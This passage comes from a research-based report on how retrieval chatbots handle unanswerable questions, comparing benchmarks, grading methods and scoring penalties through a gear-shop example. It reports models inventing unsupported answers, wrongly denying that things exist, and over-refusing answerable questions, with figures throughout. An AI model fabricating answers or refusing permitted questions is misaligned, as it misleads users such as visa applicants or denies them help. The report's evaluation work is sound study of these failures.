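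GPT-4o answered under several prompts. Under the basic prompt, it had to cite a numbered fact, or write "no citation" if none was relevant. Under the conservative prompt, it had to rely strictly on the context or reply "I don't know". The model received the five nearest pairs in some runs and all the remaining pairs on the subject in others.

| Prompt | Pairs supplied | Abstained | Answers at least partly correct |
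|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Five nearest | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| Basic | All remaining | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| Conservative | Five nearest | 60.7% | 33.1% |
| Conservative | All remaining | 49.2% | 25.0% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model answered. With the five nearest pairs and the basic prompt, the percentages work out to 198 answers, of which 139 were mostly incorrect. With the conservative prompt, the model gave 130 answers, of which 87 (about a quarter of all questions asked) were mostly incorrect. "Mostly incorrect" includes replies that left out a deadline or a condition of eligibility, so some of the 87 were incomplete rather than false. Leaving out a deadline may still harm a visa applicant as much as a false answer would.

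These figures are the best support for counting true but unsupported answers as failures. When GPT-4o went beyond the context on these subjects, it gave mostly incorrect answers about twice as often as it gave answers that were at least partly correct. The ratio could be much better for a newer model, or for a subject better covered in the model's training data.

The overall rate also averages over large differences between subjects. With the conservative prompt and the five nearest pairs, GPT-4o abstained on 84% of the driving questions but only 51% of the pension questions. A buyer can't assume that a model's rate on one set of documents will hold for another. GovTech, the agency behind KnowOrNot, has since tested many more models this way. Its *Responsible AI Benchmark* applied the method to the same four subjects, and the successor, *Responsible AI Bench*, covered 79 models in its August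 2026 run.

Having a second model check live answers against the web may not be an adequate substitute for such tests, because it can miss many incorrect answers. Foo and colleagues tried this with a version of Gemini that could search. It rated 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual and 21% as non-factual, and was uncertain about the rest. Its non-factual ratings were reliable, since 98.7% of the answers that received them were mostly incorrect, but so were about two-thirds of the answers it rated as factual.

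### When a reply half declines

PolicyBench supports the claim that abstentions are easy to grade. GPT-4.1, the judge the team chose, disagreed with human labels on only 4 of 338 replies. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for the judges that check support in Google's FACTS benchmark. The two kappas come from different sets of replies, but the gap is very large.

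Grading gets harder when a system hedges. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested systems on 245 Korean regional policy reports, with 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. Their own system, also called MARO, passes each question through five language-model agents. It answered the unanswerable questions in three runs and never cleanly refused one. In 24 of the 30 replies it acknowledged that evidence was missing but then supplied related or insufficient information, and in the other six it answered without acknowledging the gap.

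An LLM judge and human reviewers agreed in only 45 of 80 cases on whether a reply had declined to answer. A simple rule based on set phrases and reply length agreed with the reviewers in 67. The researchers count refusals, hedges and answers separately, because a yes-or-no score would mislabel a hedge as either a refusal or an answer. Not all hedges are harmful. A reply that gives a sleeping-bag rule may mislead readers if it offers the rule as a guide to tents, but not if it clearly says the rule is for sleeping bags. Testers need to decide how to count each kind of hedge before reading the replies.

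The MARO study also shows that a test made up only of unanswerable questions would miss refusals of answerable ones. In every run, a plain retrieval-grounded system refused all 10 unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. KnowOrNot's leave-one-out test has the same limitation. The simplest remedy is to ask each question twice, once with the fact that answers it hidden and once with that fact restored.

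### Questions from the news

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, take a broader view of what a chatbot should decline. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, comes from the software company Salesforce and generates six types of request:

- underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no place named
- requests that rest on a false assumption
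- nonsense
- requests for a format the system can't handle, such as a photo from a text-only chatbot
- unsafe requests
- out-of-database requests, which fit the subject but have no answer in the documents

For the first five types, a language model writes the request from a randomly chosen document, and a second prompt is used to check that the request fits the definition of its type. For out-of-database requests, the software extracts key phrases from the knowledge base and collects recent news articles about them. For the gear shop, the phrase "sleeping bag" might lead to a report about a new safety standard. A language model writes a question and answer from the article. The software then searches the shop's documents for the most relevant chunks, and a language model checks each chunk for the answer. The software keeps the question only if none of the chunks contains the answer.

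Unlike leave-one-out, this method doesn't change the knowledge base and can test the real search engine. The facts are also probably too recent for the model to have learned in training, so it can't easily answer correctly from memory. The drawback is that the shop's customers are more likely to ask about an old unwritten rule than about this week's news.

An LLM judge grades the responses in two ways. The unanswered ratio is the share of requests that the system rejects. The acceptable ratio is the share of responses that meet the criteria for their type. Asking which place the user means is acceptable for the pet question, while a request for a photo calls for a statement that the chatbot can't supply one. A refusal that gives the wrong reason can therefore count as unanswered but not acceptable. A joint score adds in the answerable questions:

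joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

Peng and colleagues tested 27 combinations of search components with several language models and prompts, using knowledge bases taken from Wikipedia. No configuration was best everywhere. The top three search setups for TriviaQA, a trivia question set, did not overlap with the top three for MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. This may be partly chance, because the top three TriviaQA scores were within 0.2 points of each other. There is clearer evidence that correctness alone is a poor guide. On TriviaQA, one of the setups that tied for the highest correctness, at 88.4%, had the lowest acceptable ratio, at 49.0%.

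The choice of weights in the joint score can change which setup scores best. On MuSiQue, one prompt change lowered correctness from 49.0% to 44.0% and raised the acceptable ratio from 61.7% to 85.8%. Under the paper's formula, the joint score rises from 52.8% to 56.5%, though the paper prints higher figures for both that do not follow from the formula. A buyer who put more than about 83% of the weight on correctness would keep the original prompt.

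The average over six types of request can also mislead someone who cares mainly about gaps in the documents. In the comparison of language models on TriviaQA, GPT-4o's acceptable ratio was 52.5% overall, but 81% for out-of-database requests and 17% for underspecified ones.

### Editing the passage

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a question and passage that leading models handle correctly, then alters one or the other so that the answer no longer follows. It has 176 recipes for these edits, in six categories: missing information, contradiction, ambiguity, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and questions of opinion that facts can't settle. In the gear shop's policy, an edit might delete the words "14 days" from the sleeping-bag rule, or add a sentence giving 21 days for the same item.

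Each category has three strengths. The mildest edits leave the question answerable, to test whether models refuse too readily, while models should refuse to answer after the stronger ones. Several language models write the edits, and an edit enters the benchmark only if all of them approve it. Agreement was hard to get, partly because models approved other models' edits less often than their own (82.1% versus 91.0% on average, on one of the two benchmarks). A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage benchmark and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document one.

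Among the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with a single passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest with several documents, at 47.4%. A refusal counted only if the model also chose the correct code for the reason. A model that declined because information was missing, when the real defect was a contradiction, got no credit. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have refused more than 47.4% of the questions.

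GPT-4o's results on these measures differed widely. Given a single passage, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason for just 54.1% of its refusals and refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models generally handled missing information best, and that is the defect closest to the tent question, so the headline figures probably overstate the danger for an organisation worried about gaps in its documents. The test also gives each model its passages, so it does not measure search, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

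### Realism, cost and proof of absence

Other researchers invent the documents so that they can control what information is missing. *RECTIFY* (2026) uses 30 short documents about 10 fictional companies, with 84 answerable questions and 16 unanswerable ones. Its designers know everything the documents contain, but they concede that the document set is narrower than a real company's.

An easier method is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) describes RefuNQ, a dataset made by inserting non-existent things into ordinary search questions. The shop could ask about a tent model that nobody makes. The documents certainly won't contain the answer, but a chatbot that replies "that tent doesn't exist" would be right, so the test can't catch premise denial, where a chatbot wrongly says that a real thing doesn't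 exist.

*MTRAG-UN* (2026) collected 666 conversations written by human annotators, who had to include at least two unanswerable questions in each. A question counted as unanswerable if the annotator could find no relevant passage.

| Method | Why the answer should be absent | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a fact | The tester removed it and filtered out overlaps | Real subject, simplified knowledge base | Low, as software does most of the work |
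| Use recent news | The fact is new, and a search found no match | Real documents and search, but unusual questions | Low to moderate |
| Edit the passage | The edit removed or spoiled it | Real text with an artificial defect, no search | Moderate, as several models check each edit |
| Invent the documents | The tester wrote all of them | Low | Low for a small set |
| Have people write questions | A person searched and found nothing | High | High |

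No method is best on all three counts, and the choice also depends on the tester's access to the system. An operator can remove a page from a test copy of the chatbot, while an outside auditor usually has to use the documents as they are and show that the answer isn't in them.

### Are the questions too easy to spot?

Critics object that a model may recognise and decline an artificial question but still invent answers for real customers. There is good evidence that machine-made questions can be too easy. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared questions written by crowdworkers with two automatically generated sets. One set was made by swapping names, numbers and antonyms in existing questions, and the other by pairing questions with different paragraphs from the same article. The best score on the crowdworkers' questions was 15.4 points lower than the best score on either automatic set.

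More recent generators have the same problem. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) built questions that require several linked facts, and every system it tested gave fewer acceptable responses to these than to questions from UAEval4RAG. Similarly, GPT-4o responded acceptably to more than 80% of the out-of-database requests drawn from news, but abstained on only 40–61% of the PolicyBench questions when given the five nearest pairs and the basic or conservative prompt. The documents, prompts and grading all differed, so the type of question explains at most part of that gap.

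Leave-one-out avoids part of the objection. The sleeping-bag question was an ordinary answerable question before the software hid its fact, so nothing in its wording shows that it can no longer be answered. The method is weaker when it comes to the passages. The filter keeps only pairs that are well separated, which removes the closest near-misses, and Rayeed and colleagues found that near-misses encourage a model to guess the most. The filter therefore helps ensure a real gap in the documents but probably also makes the test easier than real use.

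The style of the questions also matters. A language model told to write test questions produces neat, complete sentences, while customers write things like "tent return??". Foo and colleagues suggest having the model write as different kinds of user. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) warns of another bias, in which questions generated from passages that one search engine retrieved could favor chatbots with a similar search engine.

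An easy test is still useful because a chatbot that makes up answers to easy questions has a real problem. A chatbot that passes may still make up answers to harder questions, so a good result needs more support than a bad one, ideally from tests that use questions real users have asked.

### Is the answer really absent?

The second objection, that a question labelled unanswerable may have an answer in the documents, is harder to meet. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions, they found that 7 had answers, even though each question concerned only a single paragraph. An answer is easier to miss in a knowledge base the size of GOV.UK Chat's, which had about 700,000 chunks.

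A question labelled unanswerable because one document lacks the answer may also be answerable from another document in the collection. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 800 questions that were unanswerable from a given Wikipedia article and found that some had answers elsewhere on the web. Similarly, the shop's returns policy might omit tents while an old blog post in the knowledge base gives the rule.

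Searching the documents for an answer reduces the risk of wrongly labelling a question unanswerable, but can't remove it. UAEval4RAG checks only the chunks its search retrieves, so it will miss any answer outside them. If the chatbot's search misses the same answer and the chatbot declines, the test records a correct abstention when it should record an over-refusal. Khoeurn and colleagues documented a search for each of their 10 unanswerable questions, and an expert reviewed them all, but they state that these records "do not prove" that no reading of a question is answerable.

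Creating a gap in the documents is safer than looking for one. Testers can ask about facts newer than the documents, as Thakur and colleagues did with Minecraft, or delete a fact they know is there. But a deleted fact may still appear in another passage. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of several datasets. With a standard search, the system still answered 18.0% of the questions from one dataset correctly, and 3.8% of those from another. Some of these answers may have come from parametric knowledge, which would be a failure to abstain, and others from a passage that repeated the deleted fact, which would make the question faulty. The totals don't show how many were of each kind.

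A tester can separate made-up answers from supported ones by reading every answer counted as a failure and looking for a passage that supports it. If there is one, the tester removes the question from the test. This takes far less time than proving in advance that the documents answer none of the questions, although a few of the abstentions need the same check in case the chatbot declined a question the documents do answer.

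It is also possible to estimate how much damage the remaining errors could do. Suppose that 7% of the questions have answers after all, as in the SQuAD sample, and that the chatbot answers every one of them properly. If m is the measured failure rate and t is the true rate on the questions that really are unanswerable, then:

m = 0.07 + 0.93t

A measured rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 35%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But the faulty questions could account for all of a measured rate of 5%, so the better the chatbot, the more carefully the tester has to check the questions.

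## The case for letting a chatbot answer beyond its documents

A chatbot that declines every question can pass any test of unanswerable questions, but it doesn't help anyone. Some researchers and product teams think a chatbot should use what it learned in training whenever that gives the customer a true answer.

Suppose a customer asks the gear shop's chatbot whether a tent has to be dry before it goes back in its bag. The shop's pages don't mention this, but a language model can almost certainly answer correctly, because so many camping guides warn that a tent packed damp grows mould. If the chatbot declines to answer, the customer either phones the shop or packs the tent wet.

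Declining to answer also costs the operator money. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, an agent that can't answer asks the user to rephrase. After two such requests, according to Microsoft, it starts a procedure called "Escalate", which operators often use to pass the customer to staff. A product team judged on the share of conversations that end without staff will count that handoff as a failure.

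Copilot Studio lets operators choose whether an agent can answer beyond its documents. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* describes a "General Knowledge" setting that lets an agent attempt questions it has no information on, and advises operators to turn it off if they want answers only from their own documents. Another Microsoft page calls the setting "Allow ungrounded responses". When it is on, the agent falls back on the language model if the documents don't contain an answer, and Microsoft notes that the agent will also answer questions outside its subject.

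Some users want a chatbot to keep answering when its documents fall short. *Enable fallback answers when documentation is incomplete*, a feature request on the community site of Guru, which sells workplace knowledge software, asks for a chatbot that can step outside the documents "in a clearly marked way". It asks for each part of a reply to be tagged as "document-based" or "inferred", and calls this "the best of both worlds".

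### How often models are right without enough text

The main evidence for this view comes from Joren and colleagues, who call it "heavy-handed" to abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient. To test this, they first had to sort questions by whether the text was sufficient. They labelled 115 difficult cases by hand, then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a definition of sufficient text and one worked example. They instructed the model to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, answer each one, and then give a verdict. It matched the human labels 93% of the time without seeing the correct answers. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched them only 81% of the time.

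The researchers used this judge to sort questions from three public datasets. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, while Musique and HotPotQA have many questions that require several linked facts. The retrieved text was insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions and 22.6% of the FreshQA ones. On the questions with insufficient text, the models gave correct answers at these rates:

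| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

A chatbot that always declined when the text was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. Parametric knowledge alone does not explain them all, since models still answered many questions correctly after the researchers excluded those the models could answer without any text. In some of these cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A model could answer by combining that list with parametric knowledge of the sitcom, but a strict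 support check would fail that answer.

The results on the hand-labelled cases are much less favourable. The text was insufficient in 52 of them, and the published percentages work out to 5 correct and 21 wrong answers for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 5 and 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 and 8 for GPT-4o. The models abstained on the rest. Across all five models tested, between 15% and 40% of the replies were wrong answers. The set is small, but the researchers deliberately included text that was closely related to the question and still insufficient. These cases therefore resemble the tent question, where the chatbot is given a rule for sleeping bags, more closely than the public datasets do.

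Joren and colleagues still recommend that the model abstain when the risk of a wrong answer passes a chosen limit. They predict that risk from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. On HotPotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, this raised its accuracy by over 5% compared with using the model's estimate alone. With Gemma on Musique, adding the sufficiency label made no improvement.

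### Four cases

Shin and colleagues set out what a chatbot should do in each of four cases, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. They train a model on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better.

| | The passages contain the answer | The passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from parametric knowledge |
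| The model does not know it | Answer from the passages | Abstain |

The dispute is about the top right cell. A tester using KnowOrNot would want the chatbot to abstain there, but Shin and colleagues rate "I don't know" as one of the worse replies because the system as a whole has the answer.

They are stricter about the bottom right cell, where neither the model nor the passages contain the answer. There, even a true answer counts as a worse reply, because it can only be a lucky guess.

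It is hard, however, to tell whether a model has learned an answer or guessed it correctly. The researchers check this by asking the model repeatedly without passages. A model that guessed "30 days" for every shop would pass the check for tents at the gear shop, even though it has no information about the shop, and would be wrong about the next shop, which allows 14. The check is more reliable for the public facts in the study's benchmarks than for one organisation's rules.

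After training, a version of Qwen3-8B correctly answered 60.6% of the questions in the top right cell but abstained on only 40.8% of those in the bottom right. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 50.4% and 75.9%. Neither of these small models was both helpful and cautious.

### When a model refuses what it knows

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often unhelpful passages stop a model from answering a question it can answer without them. The researchers asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, factual questions in Chinese. To identify the ones it could answer from what it learned in training, they asked it each question repeatedly without passages.

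With no passages, the model refused none of the questions it could answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of those questions and answered another 50% wrongly. The irrelevant passages did not make it better at choosing which questions to refuse, since, judging by the published rates, it also refused about 37% of the questions it could not answer. When one of the ten passages was relevant, its refusals fell to zero.

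Training a model to refuse can make it turn down more questions it could have answered. One method teaches it to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong earlier. With ten irrelevant passages, the retrained model refused 67.8% of the questions it could have answered. Another method trains the model with irrelevant passages in the prompt, and rewards an answer when the model can answer correctly and a refusal when it can't. This cut the figure to 27.0%, but when a relevant passage was present, the model's overall accuracy was 78.7%, down from 86.3% before any retraining.

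Zhou and colleagues call all of these refusals "over-refusal", using the term for more than refusals of questions that the knowledge base answers. If the ten passages are all the chatbot has, Foo and colleagues would count the same refusals as correct abstentions. Anyone comparing published over-refusal rates needs to check which definition each paper uses.

### Private facts, changing facts and hidden sources

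Critics of answering beyond the documents reply that the model often has nothing true to add. Its training data may explain how to dry a tent, but it can't include one shop's unwritten rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* argues that a chatbot that answers public questions from what it learned in training will invent answers about contracts or medical records, where that training provides no correct answer. This is a hypothesis, since the study's questions were all about public facts.

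PolicyBench gives some support for it, since most of GPT-4o's answers there were poor, although government policy is public too. The results from Joren and colleagues also support it for facts that change. All four models in their table did worst on FreshQA, the dataset about changing facts, though its questions differ from those in the other datasets in more than subject.

A second problem is that customers usually can't see where a sentence came from. If a reply gives the sleeping-bag rule from the returns policy and then adds a guess about tents, both parts read like shop policy. The customer can check a general tip about mould elsewhere, but can check a made-up returns period only by asking the shop, which the chatbot was meant to make unnecessary.

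Labelling answers that go beyond the documents could help. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to take one of two routes. If the passages are sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. If they aren't, it gives its best answer from parametric knowledge and warns that the answer may be wrong. The model earns 0.5 points for using the right format and 1 more for choosing the right route. Accurate quotation and a correct answer earn further points only on the first route, so the model may answer from parametric knowledge but earns nothing extra for being right. Zhao and colleagues also treat a correct answer with no evidence behind it as a flaw, so they agree with the critics about unlabelled answers.

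A label will be wrong if the model misjudges what its documents cover. A model that wrongly applies the sleeping-bag rule to tents will mark "14 days" as document-based, and the customer will trust the answer more than if it had no label. Testers also disagree about labelled guesses. Under Mohammadi's rubric, these are unsupported claims, while the person who wrote the Guru request would call them good replies.

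### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Much of this argument is about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and a scoring rule can state that as a number. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the chatbot has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining only if this is more than 0, which means:

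p > k/(k + 1)

The chatbot should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if k = 1, more than 80% likely if k = 4, and more than 90% likely if k = 9.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) first choose a confidence threshold t, then set the penalty k at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. (For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They mainly argue that most tests set k at 0, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They note that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a chatbot graded this way still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

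Better models would make fewer wrong guesses, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. The tent question has none until someone writes the rule down.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Chatbot A answers all of them and gets 86 right and 14 wrong. Chatbot B gets 69 right and 3 wrong, and declines to answer the other 28.

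| Penalty k | Confidence needed to answer | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 86 | 69 |
| 1 | 50% | 72 | 66 |
| 2 | 67% | 58 | 63 |
| 4 | 80% | 30 | 57 |
| 9 | 90% | −40 | 42 |

On accuracy alone, A wins easily, but at k = 4, B wins 57 to 30. They tie when 86 − 14k = 69 − 3k, which gives k = 17/11, or about 1.55.

If both chatbots did equally well on the 72 questions that B answered, then A got 17 of the other 28 right and 11 wrong. That is 61% right, which matches the confidence needed at k = 1.55. A buyer comparing two chatbots can learn a lot by reading one chatbot's answers to the questions the other declined.

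The same calculation gives very different break-even penalties for the published results. On the hand-labelled cases with insufficient text, GPT-4o gave 12 right and 8 wrong answers, so answering was worthwhile at any penalty below 1.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right and 21 wrong, so answering was worthwhile only at penalties below about 0.24. On PolicyBench, with the conservative prompt and the five nearest pairs, GPT-4o's answers would have been worth giving only at penalties below about 0.5, even if every partly correct answer counted as right.

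In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this comparison, asking four leading models 4,326 factual questions with no documents from the researchers. They tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. The safeguard therefore lowers ordinary accuracy, but it gives a higher score when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5.

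The models were also told how they would be scored, and they abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At scoring rules equivalent to k = 3 and k = 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. Telling a chatbot the penalty doesn't guarantee that it can judge how likely it is to be right.

### What the score leaves out

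The rule treats declining as free, which is the assumption that supporters of answering object to most. A tester can fix this by charging c points for each abstention. The chatbot should then answer when:

p > (k − c)/(k + 1)

If k is 4 and each refusal loses half a point, the confidence needed to justify answering falls from 80% to 70%. In the invented test, if each refusal loses c points, B's score at k = 4 becomes 57 − 28c. This stays above A's 30 until c reaches about 0.96, nearly the value of a correct answer. At k = 2, B leads by only 5 points, and a deduction of 0.18 per refusal erases that lead.

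The rule also doesn't settle how to score a true answer that the documents don't support. Suppose 10 of A's 86 correct answers came from parametric knowledge. If they count as correct, A scores 30 at k = 4. If they earn no points, it scores 20. If they count as violations and lose 4 points each, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* scores them on canary questions in its commercial comparison, it scores −20. Readers can't see this 50-point range from the total alone, so it is better to count these answers separately and show the score under each rule.

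A buyer's choice of rule should depend partly on the subject of the question. A true answer about drying a tent helps the customer, and someone at the shop can confirm it. A correct guess about the shop's returns period is much weaker evidence of a good chatbot, because the same guess would be false at a shop with a different period, or at this one after the period changes. The shop could allow general knowledge for camping advice and forbid it for prices, returns and safety limits, then test the two groups of questions separately.

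### Who should choose the penalty

Kalai and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The 2026 paper gives the example that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in each question, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and testing with several different penalties.

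A buyer has an easier task than a benchmark designer because the buyer has only one application and a known group of users. The gear shop could estimate that a correct answer saves it £4 in staff time and that a wrong one costs it £12 in refunds and complaints. That gives k = 3 and a confidence threshold of 75%. If a refusal leads to a phone call, the cost of the call belongs in c, unless the estimated saving from a correct answer already includes it.

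But the operator doesn't bear all the harm from wrong answers. A customer who is wrongly told that a tent can't be returned loses the price of the tent, and the shop may never find out. A visa applicant who misses a deadline loses far more than the government office that runs the chatbot. An operator that counts only its own savings will set k too low. For a public service, an auditor or someone who represents the users should help choose k, and it should be higher for questions about eligibility or deadlines than for questions about opening hours.

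The vendor should not choose k, the penalty for a wrong answer, because it can pick a value at which its own product wins. Whoever chooses k should fix it before seeing any results, and publish the number of correct, wrong and declined answers along with the score. In the invented test, a reader who thinks k = 4 is too harsh can then work out that A wins at any penalty below 1.55, and decide whether the penalty for a wrong answer about a tent should be that low.

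## Whether instructions and better search stop unsupported answers

Suppose the gear shop's chatbot has told a customer that tents have a 14-day return period. The vendor will probably suggest a stricter instruction, better search or a newer model. If one of these reliably stopped made-up answers, a buyer could check a few settings instead of testing replies.

Earlier results are mixed. Mohammadi's added instruction cut one model's unsupported claims from 71% to zero, but GPT-4o still answered 39% of the PolicyBench questions when instructed to rely strictly on the five nearest pairs. Joren and colleagues' ideal chatbot would use its own knowledge when it can and abstain when it can't, which also depends on detecting gaps in that knowledge.

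### Questions from before and after a date

Thakur and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these remedies. For their Minecraft benchmark, *DeclineCraft*, they needed questions that neither the documents nor a model's training could answer. The game's developers keep adding items, and its wiki's history shows when each page first appeared, so the researchers could set a cut-off of 31 March 2025. The chatbots could search 2,642 pages as they stood on that date, and the unanswerable questions drew on 170 pages created later.

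To write each question, a language model first read three random passages from the old pages and wrote a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. Software then picked one of the five passages most similar to the scene. This passage came from the old pages if the question was meant to be answerable and from the new pages if it was not. The language model listed facts from the passage, leaving out any that also appeared in a few comparison passages from the old pages, and wrote a question about one of those facts.

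A second model searched the old pages to confirm that they contained answers to the answerable questions but not to the others. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones, such as those that mentioned steel, which the game doesn't have. The finished set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

Both kinds of question came from the same process, so they are hard to tell apart by wording. A simple classifier given only the phrasing, with item names removed, scored 0.57 at distinguishing them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This answers much of the objection that models can spot an artificial question.

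A model could still have read the new pages during training. To check, Thakur and colleagues asked the unanswerable questions without giving the models any documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It had probably guessed from older rules of the game, for example by assuming that a copper tool works like an iron one. The other models scored no higher, so there is no sign that they had learned the new pages.

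### Grading a premise denial

An LLM judge labelled each reply to an unanswerable question as an abstention, a premise denial or an answer. If the model says it "would need to know whether copper horse armour exists", the reply counts as an abstention because it expresses doubt. If the model says copper horse armour is not part of the game, the reply counts as a premise denial, even if the model first says that the passages don't contain the answer. The denial was true on the cut-off date, but the model had nothing that could show it was still true when the player asked.

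Three students labelled 70 of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge chose the same label as at least two of the students on 96% of these replies. Its average kappa with each student was 0.74, while the students' average kappa with each other was 0.57. Most disagreements were over replies that admitted a gap and then denied that the item existed. The sample was small and contained equal numbers of replies for each of the judge's three labels, so agreement on the full set could differ.

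The separate label for premise denials changes how some models compare. With one search, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the rates would be 72.0% and 73.9%, and the two would look about equally cautious. If a shop chose Qwen3.5 on that basis, its chatbot might tell customers that tents cannot be returned.

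### One search helps, but more searches undo part of the gain

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered the questions without documents, then with five passages from one search, then with repeated searches. With repeated searches, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and, if not, wrote follow-up questions for the search engine, for up to two more rounds. The prompt always included an instruction to decline if the model lacked the answer.

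| Average over 40 configurations | Abstention | Premise denial | Answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three rounds of search | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

One search raised the abstention rate significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none. The passages probably help the model notice what information is missing. For example, a model that reads about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour can notice that copper is not mentioned.

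Further searches lowered the abstention rate significantly in 30 configurations, raised it in none, and raised accuracy by less than a point. One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developers added after the cut-off. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After more searches, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, and listed that creature's three sizes as if the two were the same. The shop's chatbot makes the same mistake when it applies the sleeping-bag rule to a tent.

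Repeated searches probably lower the abstention rate partly by giving the model more text. In a comparison of 11 models, the average abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages from a single search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated searches. The repeated version also asked the model whether its passages were sufficient and what other information it needed, which may have implied that an answer could be found. The experiment can't separate these causes.

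Retrieving very few passages is a poor solution, however. In a separate test of eight models, going from one passage to ten lowered the average abstention rate from 58.5% to 49.9% but raised accuracy from 54.7% to 72.2%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first five passages. The next five raised accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered abstention by 2.5 points.

More sophisticated search didn't help with abstention either. The standard system combined keyword and embedding search. Adding a reranker and a model that rewrote each question into three search queries lowered the average abstention rate across 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. The abstention rate fell for all 12 models, though few of the individual drops were significant. Keyword search alone gave the highest abstention rate, 59.4%, but its accuracy was only about 66%. If the answer isn't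 in the documents, better search may only find passages that match the question more closely without answering it.

Customers who explain their situation may also get more made-up answers. When the researchers removed the opening scenes and asked only the questions, the average abstention rate for ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. A shop that tests its chatbot with bare questions could therefore see fewer made-up answers than its customers will, since many of them will first describe their situation, such as a camping trip.

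All of these figures come from one well-organised wiki about one game, and every search used the same way of splitting pages into passages. The direction of the main effects is better established than their size. An organisation with contradictory or badly dated pages could get quite different rates.

### Why another study found that search makes abstention worse

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) from Apple and Duke University reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about a first search. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

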